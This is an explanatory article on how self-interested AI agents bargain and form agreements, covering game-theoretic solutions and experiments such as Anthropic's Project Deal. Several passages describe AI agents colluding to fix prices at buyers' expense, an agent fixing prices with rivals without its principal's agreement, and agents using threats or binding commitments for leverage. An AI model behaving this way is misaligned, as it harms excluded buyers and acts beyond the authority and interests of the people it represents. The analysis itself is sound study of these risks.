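# Agreements among self-interested AI agents: judging their terms, stability, fairness and effects on outsiders

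## What an agreement between self-interested AI agents is

An AI agent is a software system that plans a step towards a goal, takes it with the tools it has, checks the result and plans again. Most of today's agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program that is trained on text and responds to instructions with text. Companies and individuals give agents work that involves another party, such as haggling with a supplier, disputing a medical bill or selling a bicycle. Increasingly, the other party also uses an agent. The two agents may then trade, divide a job, call off a price war or promise to stay out of each other's market.

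Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, expect an organisation's agents to deal increasingly with those of its partners, customers and suppliers, including some it does not know. They caution that words like "negotiating" and "colluding" describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, and do not imply human-like intent. Similarly, a self-interested agent is one that chooses by its own payoff alone, which does not require greed or malice. An agreement need not be written down. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, cite work in economics and law which argues that pricing programs may make collusion between firms more likely even without explicit communication.

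### Writing the situation down

Judging an agreement requires writing down who the parties are, what each can do, what each wants, what happens if they fail to agree, and who else the outcome affects. The last item is easy to leave out because the mathematics works without it.

In a small example market, three AI sellers offer the same product. Each chooses only how many units to sell, and the price is 22 minus the total quantity, Q. A unit costs 10 to make. Each seller's payoff, the number by which it ranks outcomes, is its profit. A seller that sells q units while the other two together sell R earns q × (12 − R − q), which is highest at q = (12 − R)/2. If all three choose this way, each sells 3 units, because the other two sell 6 and half of 12 − 6 is 3. The total is then 9 units and the price is 13, so each seller earns 3 per unit, or 9 in all. None of them can gain by changing only its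 own quantity, since selling 2 or 4 units would earn it 8. Game theorists call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, and they call competition in quantities Cournot competition.

If the three sellers act as one, their joint profit is Q × (12 − Q), which peaks at Q = 6. The price rises to 16 and the profit to 36, or 12 each if every seller supplies 2 units. The surplus from agreeing, the parties' total gain compared with no deal, is 36 − 27 = 9.

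The buyers are the people the outcome affects. Their surplus is the difference between the most they would have paid for the units they get and what they pay. With this price rule, it is the area of a triangle, Q²/2, where Q is the number of units sold, so it is 40.5 when the sellers sell 9 units and 18 when they sell 6.

| | No agreement | Acting as one |
|---|---|---|
| Total quantity | 9 | 6 |
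| Price | 13 | 16 |
| Profit of each seller | 9 | 12 |
| Buyers' surplus | 40.5 | 18 |

The payoffs in the left-hand column, 9 for each seller, are the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if talks fail. A seller that breaks off negotiations can credibly expect this Cournot payoff, so it will not sign anything that gives it less. A more pessimistic assumption is that a lone seller can count only on zero, because the other two could flood the market with 12 units and push the price down to cost. Ray's *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* rejects this assumption for a market with two such sellers, and the same objection applies to three. Sellers that flood the market also earn nothing, so there is no reason to expect self-interested sellers to do it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the theory, knew of this problem but kept the harsher assumption to represent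 the pressure that a threat can exert.

Buyers are outsiders because they had no say in the deal. An agent's principal, the person or firm it acts for, can also be an outsider. For example, a firm might tell its agent to raise profits and learn only later that the agent fixed prices with two rivals without the firm's agreement.

### Three meanings of "cooperative"

Three bodies of work use nearly the same word, and they assume different things about promises.

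Cooperative game theory starts from coalitions, which are groups of players of any size, from a single seller to the grand coalition of all three. In the simplest version, each coalition has one number, the total it can earn, and the problem is to determine which coalitions form and how their members divide that total. The theory assumes that agreements are binding, meaning that something outside the parties' own incentives, such as a court or a platform that holds deposits, makes them keep their word. Ray notes that a single number per coalition suits situations where coalitions do not affect one another. In a market they do, because what two sellers can earn together depends on how much the third one sells.

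Non-cooperative game theory assumes that no one enforces promises, so an agent will keep a promise only if doing so is in its interest when the time comes. A seller that has promised to sell 2 units does best by selling 4 if the other two sellers keep their promises. The price falls to 14, and the seller makes 16 instead of 12. If the market opens only once, the seller has no reason to keep its promise without enforcement. If the market opens every week, the other two can respond to a breach by selling more from then on. The agreement may then become self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off.

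Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both humans and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It can draw on either cooperative or non-cooperative game theory. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) reasonably call these names confusing in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, since their own agenda for cooperative AI relies primarily on non-cooperative game theory.

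Which theory fits an agreement depends on who could enforce it. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can impose terms. If several organisations share an environment with agreed rules, a breach can carry a penalty. The open internet has no central authority, so an analyst should start by assuming that a deal has to enforce itself. Enforcement also depends on what the deal contains. A marketplace operator may enforce delivery dates but refuse to enforce a price-fixing pact.

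### Gains among the parties, effects on everyone else

A Pareto improvement makes at least one member of a group better off and no member worse off, so whether a change qualifies depends on who is in the group. Cutting the total from 9 units to 6 is a Pareto improvement among the three sellers, but not among the sellers and buyers together, because the buyers are worse off.

This can happen without any seller wishing to harm the buyers. The sellers maximise Q × (12 − Q), which does not include the buyers' surplus of Q²/2. If it did, the best total quantity would be 12 rather than 6, and the price would equal the cost. Cooperation is defined by the gains of the parties to it, who here are the sellers.

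Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that better cooperative skills, the goal of their own field, should by definition benefit the agents that cooperate but may harm outsiders. Their examples include criminals who rely on reputation systems to trade with one another, bidders who collude in an auction, and groups that work together to take value from society instead of producing any. They add that societies deliberately forbid much cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam.

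Outsiders can also gain from an agreement. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe two AI agents that each supply one part of a service, at a quality between 0 and 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part, and its quality is all that matters to the public, which is "not a player in the game". Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for supplying the lower quality of the two, or 2 if they tie. If both supply 7, each gets 9. But an agent that lowers its quality to 6 gets 10, the other then has reason to go to 5, and the only equilibrium has both at 0 with a payoff of 2 each. An enforceable agreement to stay at 7 would raise each agent's payoff from 2 to 9 and the quality the public receives from 0 to 7. The parties gain by agreeing both in this game and in the sellers' market, so an observer cannot tell from their gains alone whether outsiders gain or lose.

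Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared increases in cooperative ability tend to raise welfare on balance. Their main argument is that the benefit to those who cooperate is a first-order effect, while the harm to the excluded is only a second-order effect, so the benefit will often outweigh the harm. They are right to say only "often", since in the sellers' market the excluded buyers lose 22.5 while the sellers gain 9. The hypothesis is also about ability spread across a whole society, so it gives little guidance on a particular deal whose outsiders cannot join in.

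### Whose payoff counts

The example stipulates that each agent wants profit. For a real agent, someone has to decide what its payoff measures. It could measure how well the agent achieves the goal that its training and instructions gave it, or how well the agent serves its principal's interest.

The case for focusing on the principal's interest is partly legal. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for a user, describes the user as handing over private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to make binding commitments. Under American agency law, as set out in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent in that position must act loyally for the principal's benefit, stay within its authority and keep confidences. The principal's payoff is also the natural measure of the agent's performance. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining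 in supply chains, examines whether agents advance their principals' economic interests, not whether they bargain like humans. It fixes the payoff and compares the agent's conduct with the equilibrium, which shows whether the agent creates value, gives it to the other side or destroys it through delay.

The principal's payoff is a much less reliable predictor of what an agent will do. *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out that a reply can be honest and useful to the counterparty and still cost the principal dearly. Suppose a seller asks a buyer's agent for the most it will pay, and the agent truthfully answers 500. The answer meets the standard of helpfulness and honesty, but the seller now knows it can hold out for 500.

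Attitudes to risk show the same gap. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios under an instruction that left the trade-off between risk and return open. All twelve were averse to risk, but the estimated strength of the aversion varied by a factor of nearly four. According to the fitted formula, the least risk-averse model would prefer a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% to one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, while the most risk-averse model would prefer the second. A principal who picks a model without considering this also leaves the attitude to risk up to the model. By training one small open model further, Buchanan and Foster brought its choices close to a risk attitude they had specified.

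An agent that tries to serve its principal still has to work out what the principal wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the dollar value of each option, and for how much more one option could cost than another before the person would be indifferent between them. If a model values one flight at $300 and another at $380, its answer to the second question should be $80. The two kinds of answer disagreed by large amounts, and averaging over repeated questions does not remove such a disagreement. In a negotiation, the agent's idea of a good deal for its principal could then depend on how it framed the question to itself.

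An analyst who considers only the agent's goal makes a different mistake, which is to leave out the principal. Two agents trained to close deals could reach an agreement that meets both agents' goals but that both principals would have refused. The analyst therefore needs the agent's goal to predict the terms and the principal's payoff to judge them.

### Whether a language model has a payoff at all

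Assigning payoffs to an agent assumes that its preferences are somewhat consistent. If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of numbers can represent its preferences, and a counterparty can trade it around the cycle, charging a fee for each trade. Clifton (2020) warned in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems may use a messy collection of decision rules that a utility function does not capture well.

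The evidence on the narrow question of cyclic preferences favours assigning models a payoff. The models that Buchanan and Foster tested always respected clear dominance (more return at less risk), and their rankings were free of cycles in at least 86% of the relevant cases, and in over 95% for most models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, so that their choices had consequences. The models' preferences were stable, and cycles were rarer in more capable models. Many of these preferences had no obvious source in training. Models avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome. They also ranked real-estate, retail and finance tasks low, which is a drawback for anyone who plans to have them bargain over houses.

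The models' choices also depended on things that should not matter. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one already on offer. A consistent chooser would ignore it, but it shifted every model's odds of choosing between the original two, in some cases severely. When offered two identical portfolios, most models favoured one label over the other. These shifts mostly changed how strongly a model preferred an option and seldom which option it ranked first, so they matter when two offers are close, as they often are near the end of a negotiation. The results are limited because the models had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first, and none of the twelve is among the strongest models of late 2026.

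A preference that predicts an agent's choices may still fail to motivate it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay or translation won a competition. Blind judges preferred work done for an outcome the model had ranked high over work done for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, about chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to try hard won 76.8% of its comparisons. The experiment cannot rule out that the models disbelieved the story about the sponsor. Still, anyone who hopes to keep an agent to a deal by offering something it "prefers" should first check that the offer changes what the agent does.

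*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such tests are sensitive to prompt, model, version and domain, and recommends using them to diagnose a particular system, not as evidence of a stable utility function. For an agreement between AI agents, this means assigning a payoff for a given model under given instructions, then checking it by swapping the order of the offers, adding a decoy that no sensible party would accept, and seeing whether the agent still takes the same deal. A model's own leanings have less influence under an explicit instruction to maximise profit, as in the sellers' market, than under an open-ended one.

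## Predict the terms two agents will agree on

The three sellers gain 9 by acting as one, and since they are identical, an equal split seems natural. But most agents that bargain differ in how they value money, how long they can wait and what they would get without a deal. Bargaining theory predicts how these differences affect the terms, and its predictions are most definite for two parties.

### The bargaining problem

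A two-party bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs that some agreement would give the parties. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) points out that an agreement needs the consent of both parties, but either one alone can cause disagreement.

The theory also assumes that some agreement would make both parties better off. The parties can also agree to a lottery, such as a coin toss between two deals, which each party values at the average of its payoffs from the two deals.

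The model includes nothing else about the negotiation. A dispute over tariffs and one over a bicycle have the same solution if the payoffs are the same, and Kıbrıs notes that critics object to this. A bargaining rule assigns a solution to every such problem. An analyst can use the rule to predict what the parties will do or to recommend a solution, as an arbitrator would. Analysts need both uses and should say which one they intend.

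Suppose agents A and B are dividing 100 units of money. A's utility equals its share, and B's utility is 10 times the square root of its share. Each gets a utility of zero if they fail to agree and would get 100 if it took everything. B is risk-averse, so it prefers a certain 50, which gives it a utility of 70.7, to a coin toss between 100 and nothing, which gives it an expected utility of 50. A is indifferent between the two.

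### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill, each of which fully knows the other's preferences. He laid down general conditions, or axioms, that their agreement should meet. In today's terms there are four:

- Efficiency: no feasible agreement is better for both parties.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, the parties get equal payoffs.
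- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's payoffs by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the agreement. Utilities that represent choices between lotteries have no natural unit, so the choice of unit should not matter.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements become unavailable but the one the parties would have chosen remains, they still choose it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It selects the agreement with the largest product of gains, where a party's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff.

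The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible pair of payoffs can then add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but (1, 1) has the largest product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region whose edge is the line where the payoffs add up to 2. In that region, efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only possible solution. Shrinking the region back to the feasible set removes other agreements but keeps (1, 1), so (1, 1) remains the solution by contraction independence.

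In the example, the product is x × 10√(100 − x). It peaks at about 3,849, when A gets 66.7 and B gets 33.3. An equal split gives 3,536.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap nine possessions but have no money. The product of their utility gains is largest when Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's utility rises by 12 and Jack's by 5, but the two utilities have arbitrary units, so these figures don't show that Bill did better. If the two could also pay each other, and both valued money linearly, the solution would give them equal money profits.

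### Why the risk-averse party gets less

B gets 33.3 instead of the 50 it would get from an equal split because it is less willing to risk a breakdown. Suppose the parties are close to an equal split when A demands 60. If B gives in, its payoff falls from 70.7 to 63.2, a loss of 10.6%, so holding out for 50 is worthwhile only if the risk of ending up with nothing is below 10.6%. If A gives in, its payoff falls from 60 to 50, a loss of 16.7%, so A can accept a risk of up to 16.7%. B therefore has more reason to concede. The same comparison favours A until its share reaches 66.7, where a small concession reduces both parties' payoffs by the same proportion.

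A cannot push B's share to zero because the larger A's own share grows, the more A loses if negotiations break down. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, toughness raises the risk of breakdown, so the party with the bigger share has less incentive to be tough.

Kıbrıs reports that a party's payoff under Nash's rule generally rises as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. But when a deal's results are themselves uncertain, a risk-averse party can sometimes do better.

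The terms an AI agent will agree to depend on its own attitude to risk, even when it acts for someone else. Suppose B acts for a firm that values money linearly, but B's choices fit the square-root formula. Nash's solution then predicts that the firm will receive 33.3, instead of the 50 it would get through an agent that shared its attitude. Buchanan and Foster found that models differ widely in risk aversion, which suggests that a firm could lose money this way without noticing.

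### Other rules for the same problem

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's axioms. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with monotonicity, under which B should not end up with less if the most B can get rises for every payoff A might have. Their four axioms also lead to a unique solution.

Nash's solution can violate monotonicity. In one example, agents A and B can choose a deal that gives each a payoff of 75, a deal that gives either one 100 and the other nothing, or a lottery among these. Nash's solution gives each agent 75. If a new deal worth 100 to A and 70 to B becomes available, B can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to A, yet Nash's solution moves to the new deal and B drops from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible payoff, and here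 both would rise from 75 to 76.9 through a lottery.

A drawback of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is that it can change when deals nobody would sign are ruled out. Suppose A and B both value money linearly and are dividing 100, and a marketplace rule caps A's share at 60. An equal split is still available and remains Nash's solution. But A's best payoff falls from 100 to 60 while B's stays at 100, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution shifts from an equal split to 37.5 for A and 62.5 for B.

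The egalitarian solution gives both parties the largest possible equal gain. The economist Saglam notes that the philosopher John Rawls recommended it and that Kalai characterised it with axioms in 1977. The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the payoffs. Neither solution is scale invariant, because adding or equating two parties' payoffs makes sense only if the payoffs are in a common unit.

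In the example, the egalitarian solution requires x = 10√(100 − x), which gives A 61.8. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the same because both agents' best payoffs are 100. The sum x + 10√(100 − x) peaks when A gets 75. Writing B's utility as 20 times the square root instead of 10 doesn't change B's preferences, but it changes two of the four answers.

| Rule | What it selects | A's share of 100 | A's share when B's utility has twice the scale | Axiom it gives up |
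|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 66.7 | 66.7 | None of the four |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Equal fractions of the best payoffs | 61.8 | 61.8 | Contraction independence |
| Egalitarian | Largest equal gains | 61.8 | 82.8 | Scale invariance |
| Utilitarian | Largest sum | 75 | 0 | Scale invariance |

Nash's solution is the natural starting point for predicting a deal between agents whose utilities come only from observed choices. It needs no common unit of utility and, as shown below, it agrees with a model of how agents haggle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution suits an arbitrator in a setting where new kinds of deals keep appearing, such as a growing marketplace, and where no party should lose because the options improved.

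The egalitarian solution fits when gains have an accepted unit, such as hours saved, and the parties expect to gain equally. An organisation that owns both agents may prefer the utilitarian solution because it cares about the total. That solution predicts poorly for independent parties because it ignores the disagreement point. In the example, it gives B a payoff of 50, which B would refuse if it could get 60 without a deal. When both parties value money linearly, the utilitarian solution cannot single out a split, since every split of 100 has the same total.

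Some developers already treat Nash's solution as a target. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026) argue in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* that models trained on human negotiations also learn human habits, such as accepting an early offer instead of looking for a better one. Their system proposes divisions without knowing the full feasible set, and it never left a party below its outside option. On their measure of closeness to Nash's solution, it scored 99% on artificial problems but only 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. The divisions proposed by a system described as finding "the Nash solution" may therefore be far from that solution when the payoffs come from real data.

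### Outside options and threats

The disagreement point affects the split. If both parties value money linearly and get nothing when talks fail, Nash's solution gives them 50 each. If B would instead get 20 when talks fail, the surplus is only 80. Each party gets half the surplus on top of its disagreement payoff, so A gets 40 and B gets 60. In general, B's share is (100 + B's disagreement payoff − A's disagreement payoff)/2.

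B gains 10 from a fallback that it never uses, so it is willing to spend up to 10 to get one, for example by keeping a second supplier ready. This spending doesn't increase the total that the two parties divide. If A does the same, the split returns to 50 each, and each is worse off by the amount it spent.

Under the formula, a party can also gain by making the other's fallback worse. Suppose that if talks fail, B can do damage that would lower A's payoff by 25 and B's own by 5. The disagreement payoffs become −25 and −5, and B's share is again 60. Any threat that would hurt its target more than the party making it shifts the terms in that party's favor, even if nobody carries it out. The same issue arose in choosing the disagreement point for a lone seller, whose rivals could flood the market.

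A threat works only if the target believes it. Once the talks have failed, B would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying out its threat, so the target has reason to doubt that B would do it. An agent that can bind itself to carry out a threat therefore has a bargaining advantage, but using it can destroy value. Clifton counts carried-out threats among the inefficiencies that bargaining can produce, since the threatener loses directly by causing the harm and may face retaliation or legal action. An analyst should ask whether the disagreement payoffs would arise anyway or whether one party has arranged them to gain leverage.

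### Alternating offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, modelled the talks that lead to an agreement, whereas Nash's axioms describe only the outcome. Two players divide a pie of size 1. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. This continues until one accepts.

In the main version of the model, delay reduces the value of the pie. A discount factor of 0.9 means that a payoff in the next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. Let the first proposer have a discount factor of 0.9 and the responder 0.8, so that the responder is less patient. The solution follows from what each party would get by waiting:

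1. Let x be the share the first player gets whenever it proposes, and y the share the second player gets whenever it proposes.
2. If the second player rejects an offer, it gets y one round later, which is worth 0.8y now. The first player therefore offers exactly 0.8y and keeps the rest: x = 1 − 0.8y.
3. If the first player rejects an offer, it gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The second player therefore offers exactly 0.9x: y = 1 − 0.9x.
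4. Substituting for y gives x = 1 − 0.8(1 − 0.9x), so 0.28x = 0.2 and x = 0.714.

When two players take turns proposing how to divide a surplus, the first proposer's share is (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other player's. If δ₁ = 0.9 and δ₂ = 0.8, the first player proposes to keep 71.4%, and the second accepts 28.6% at once. Patience matters more than going first in this example, since the less patient player would get only 35.7% even if it opened.

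The argument relies on subgame perfection, which requires each strategy to be optimal from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, shows that without this requirement, any division can be an equilibrium. For example, both players could insist on 50% and reject anything less. That threat is not credible, because a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values 50% tomorrow at only 45% today, and so would do better to accept an offer of 49% now. Ray then bounds the highest and lowest shares that a proposer can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium and finds that the bounds are equal, so the two-player solution is unique. He also shows that uniqueness fails with three or more players.

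The terms can depend heavily on how waiting reduces each player's payoff. Rubinstein also considers players who each lose a fixed amount per round of delay. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the responder, the proposer gets the whole pie.

The outcome of Rubinstein's model approaches Nash's solution as the delay between offers shrinks. In the earlier example, where B has the square-root utility, if both parties have the same discount factor and A proposes first, A's share is 70.1 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 67.0 with 0.99. As the factor approaches 1, A's share approaches 66.7, which is Nash's solution. This happens because A's proposal and B's proposal always give the same product of payoffs. The two proposals lie on either side of the product's peak and converge on it as the delay becomes negligible.

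When the parties differ in patience, the predicted terms approach a weighted version of Nash's solution as offers alternate faster, with the more patient party's gain counting for more. If the first proposer's discount factor is 0.9 and the other party's is 0.8, offers that alternate ten times as fast give the first proposer 68.3%, close to the limit of 67.9%. AI agents that exchange offers within seconds should therefore gain little from going first. A difference in patience still matters, and it may come more from the principals' deadlines than from the agents. Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, had already derived a solution both from axioms and from a non-cooperative model of negotiation. When both methods lead to the same terms, an analyst can trust the prediction more.

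The alternating-offers model also limits the effect of an outside option. Suppose both parties value money linearly and have a discount factor of 0.9, and B can leave at any time for a payoff of 20. As the responder, B would get 47.4 by staying, so a threat to leave for 20 is not credible and the terms do not change. The split of 40 and 60 applies if 20 is what B gets when outside events end the talks, or what B has while they continue. An analyst therefore needs to know when a party would receive its fallback.

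How the parties treat each other during the talks also affects the terms. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) have the parties play a game in each round that ends without agreement, and their actions in it determine their payoffs for that round. The model can have multiple equilibria, so it can predict a set of possible terms instead of a single split. An example of this situation is two sellers negotiating a truce while still competing on price.

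### Private information

In Rubinstein's basic model, the parties agree in the first round because each can work out what the other will accept. A real agent often doesn't know what its counterparty will accept, and the counterparty has reason to hide it. The buyer's agent that truthfully told a seller it would pay 500 gave away its bargaining position.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this secrecy generally prevents some deals that would benefit both parties. In their model, a seller owns one object that a buyer may want. Each knows its own value for the object but only the probability distribution of the other's. The values are independent, every value in a party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap. If both parties act in their own interest, take part voluntarily and receive no subsidy, no procedure can ensure that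 they trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem covers every procedure because a coordinator can imitate any of them. The coordinator privately asks each party for its values, works out what they would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. If a party could gain by lying to the coordinator, it could have gained by behaving differently in the original procedure, so the parties' original behavior was not an equilibrium. So it is enough to study procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

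Getting a buyer and a seller to report their values honestly costs money. One way is to charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's reported value, so that neither party's report affects its own price. But then each party receives the whole gain from the trade, and someone else has to cover the gap between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average gain from efficient trade is 16.7, counting cases without trade as zero. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible also averages 16.7.

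The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a simple procedure for this case, called a double auction. Both parties name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. A seller who asks for more gets a higher price if they trade, but is less likely to trade. In the equilibrium they found, a seller with value s balances these effects by asking for ⅔s + 25, and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 8.3.

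A seller with a value of 30 then asks for 45, a buyer with a value of 70 offers 55, and they trade at 50. If the seller's value is 40 and the buyer's is 60, the seller asks for 51.7 and the buyer offers 48.3, so they don't trade, although a trade would have created a gain of 20. Trade happens only if the buyer's value is at least 25 higher than the seller's.

About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the less valuable ones, so the parties still capture 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure does better in this case. A marketplace operator therefore cannot recover the remaining 16% by redesigning the protocol, and a failed negotiation is not in itself evidence that either agent bargained badly.

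A broker can reduce the gains from trade further. If the two parties can trade only through a broker that maximises its own profit, the broker arranges a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 50. Total gains are then half of what is possible, and the broker's profit comes out of that half.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception to their theorem. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that a party's value for the object is independent of how much money it has, and find that efficient trade is then sometimes possible. Another draft of the paper lists results showing that trade approaches efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. The loss therefore matters most when two agents negotiate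 in isolation over something with no market price.

### Incompatible demands

Agents can fail to agree even when they know each other's payoffs perfectly. Suppose A and B each demand a share of 100 without seeing the other's demand. Each gets what it asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and nothing otherwise. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, such as 50 and 50 or 90 and 10. The agents cannot work out from rationality alone which equilibrium to expect, and if A demands 60 and B demands 50, both get nothing.

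An agent that can commit to a demand may win better terms, but commitments can also lead to a clash. If A can bind itself to demand 70 before B moves, B's best reply is to take 30. B has the same reason to commit first, and if both bind themselves to 70, neither can back down. Clifton discusses such commitment races for AI systems and compares them to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to be seen throwing out the steering wheel first. Greater transparency may help an agent notice a rival's dangerous commitment in time to avoid a clash, but it also gives the rival more reason to commit, because a commitment only influences agents that know about it.

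Clifton takes three explanations for destructive conflict between rational parties from the political scientist James Fearon: the parties cannot credibly promise to keep a settlement, they have private information, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton considers the last the least plausible, because the parties can hold a lottery for something they cannot divide. Suppose an asset is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning a fight for it, and each party would lose 15 by fighting. On average, A would gain 45 from the fight and B would gain 25. If both trust a simulation that gives the same odds, they can let it award the asset, which raises their average gains to 60 and 40. This works only if the loser can be relied on to hand over the asset.

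Two agents with different standards of fairness can fail in the same way even if neither is trying to exploit the other. In the earlier example with B's square-root utility, if A's developers trained it to insist on Nash's solution and B's developers trained it to insist on the egalitarian one, A would demand 66.7 and B would demand 38.2. Both demands follow from reasonable axioms, but they add up to 104.9, which is 4.9 more than there is to divide. If neither agent gives way, they lose the whole 100.

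Always giving way does not solve the problem either, since an agent's counterparties would learn to adopt whatever standard favours them. As a compromise, A can accept B's proposal most of the time. B's payoff is 61.8 under its own standard and 57.7 under A's, so if A accepts with a probability of 93%, B expects no more than A's standard would have given it. B then has no reason to pretend to hold a different standard, and A expects 57.7 instead of zero. However, 7% of such negotiations fail, and A has to be able to commit to refusing that often. Safe Pareto improvements, which replace the outcome of a clash with one that is better for both parties, also depend on credible commitments.

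## Compare the prediction with how AI agents bargain

Nash assumed that the two parties are equally skilled at bargaining, and Rubinstein assumed that each can work out what the other will accept. AI agents often meet neither assumption, and experiments show how their deals differ from the predictions.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) judges agents' deals against the solutions of Nash and Rubinstein. When the parties have private information, that standard is too strict, because even perfectly rational agents lose some of the gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* instead compares its agents with an equilibrium that allows for private information, in which the parties settle within two rounds whenever a deal would create a gain.

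The language models in that study reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before losses from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay cut their gains to 66.2% of the maximum, against 96.4% in equilibrium, so they lost far more by bargaining too long than by missing deals. The figures that exclude delay may be more relevant for agents that exchange offers within seconds, but those that include it matter if each round holds up a delivery.

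### Project Deal

In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long market in its San Francisco office in which its Claude models traded employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that 69 employees volunteered. Each had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. One volunteer asked their agent to bargain in the style of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout.

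The agents traded in a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. A program gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could post an item, make an offer or close a deal. They wrote in ordinary language and never consulted the employees they represented. In one negotiation, a seller's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike that needed repairs, and the buyer's agent offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they agreed on $65. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

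Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time, with the same people and instructions. In two of them, including the one that determined the real exchange, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest, instead. The volunteers did not know this until they had completed a survey. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

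| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so having the better model was worth about 12% or 13% of the price to a buyer or a seller. Some differences were much larger. A Haiku agent sold the folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65. Another Haiku agent asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and accepted $35 after the buyer haggled, while an Opus agent asked $60 for the same ruby and got $65 after several buyers competed for it.

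Nash's solution predicts the same price for the bike in both runs, because the owners, their limits and their alternatives were the same. An analyst can allow for unequal skill by weighting the parties' gains differently, as in the version of Nash's solution for parties that differ in patience. Suppose the bike's owner would have accepted anything above $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80. If the parties were equally skilled, the predicted price would be $55. A price of $65 gives the seller 70% of the $50 surplus, and a price of $38 gives the seller 16%.

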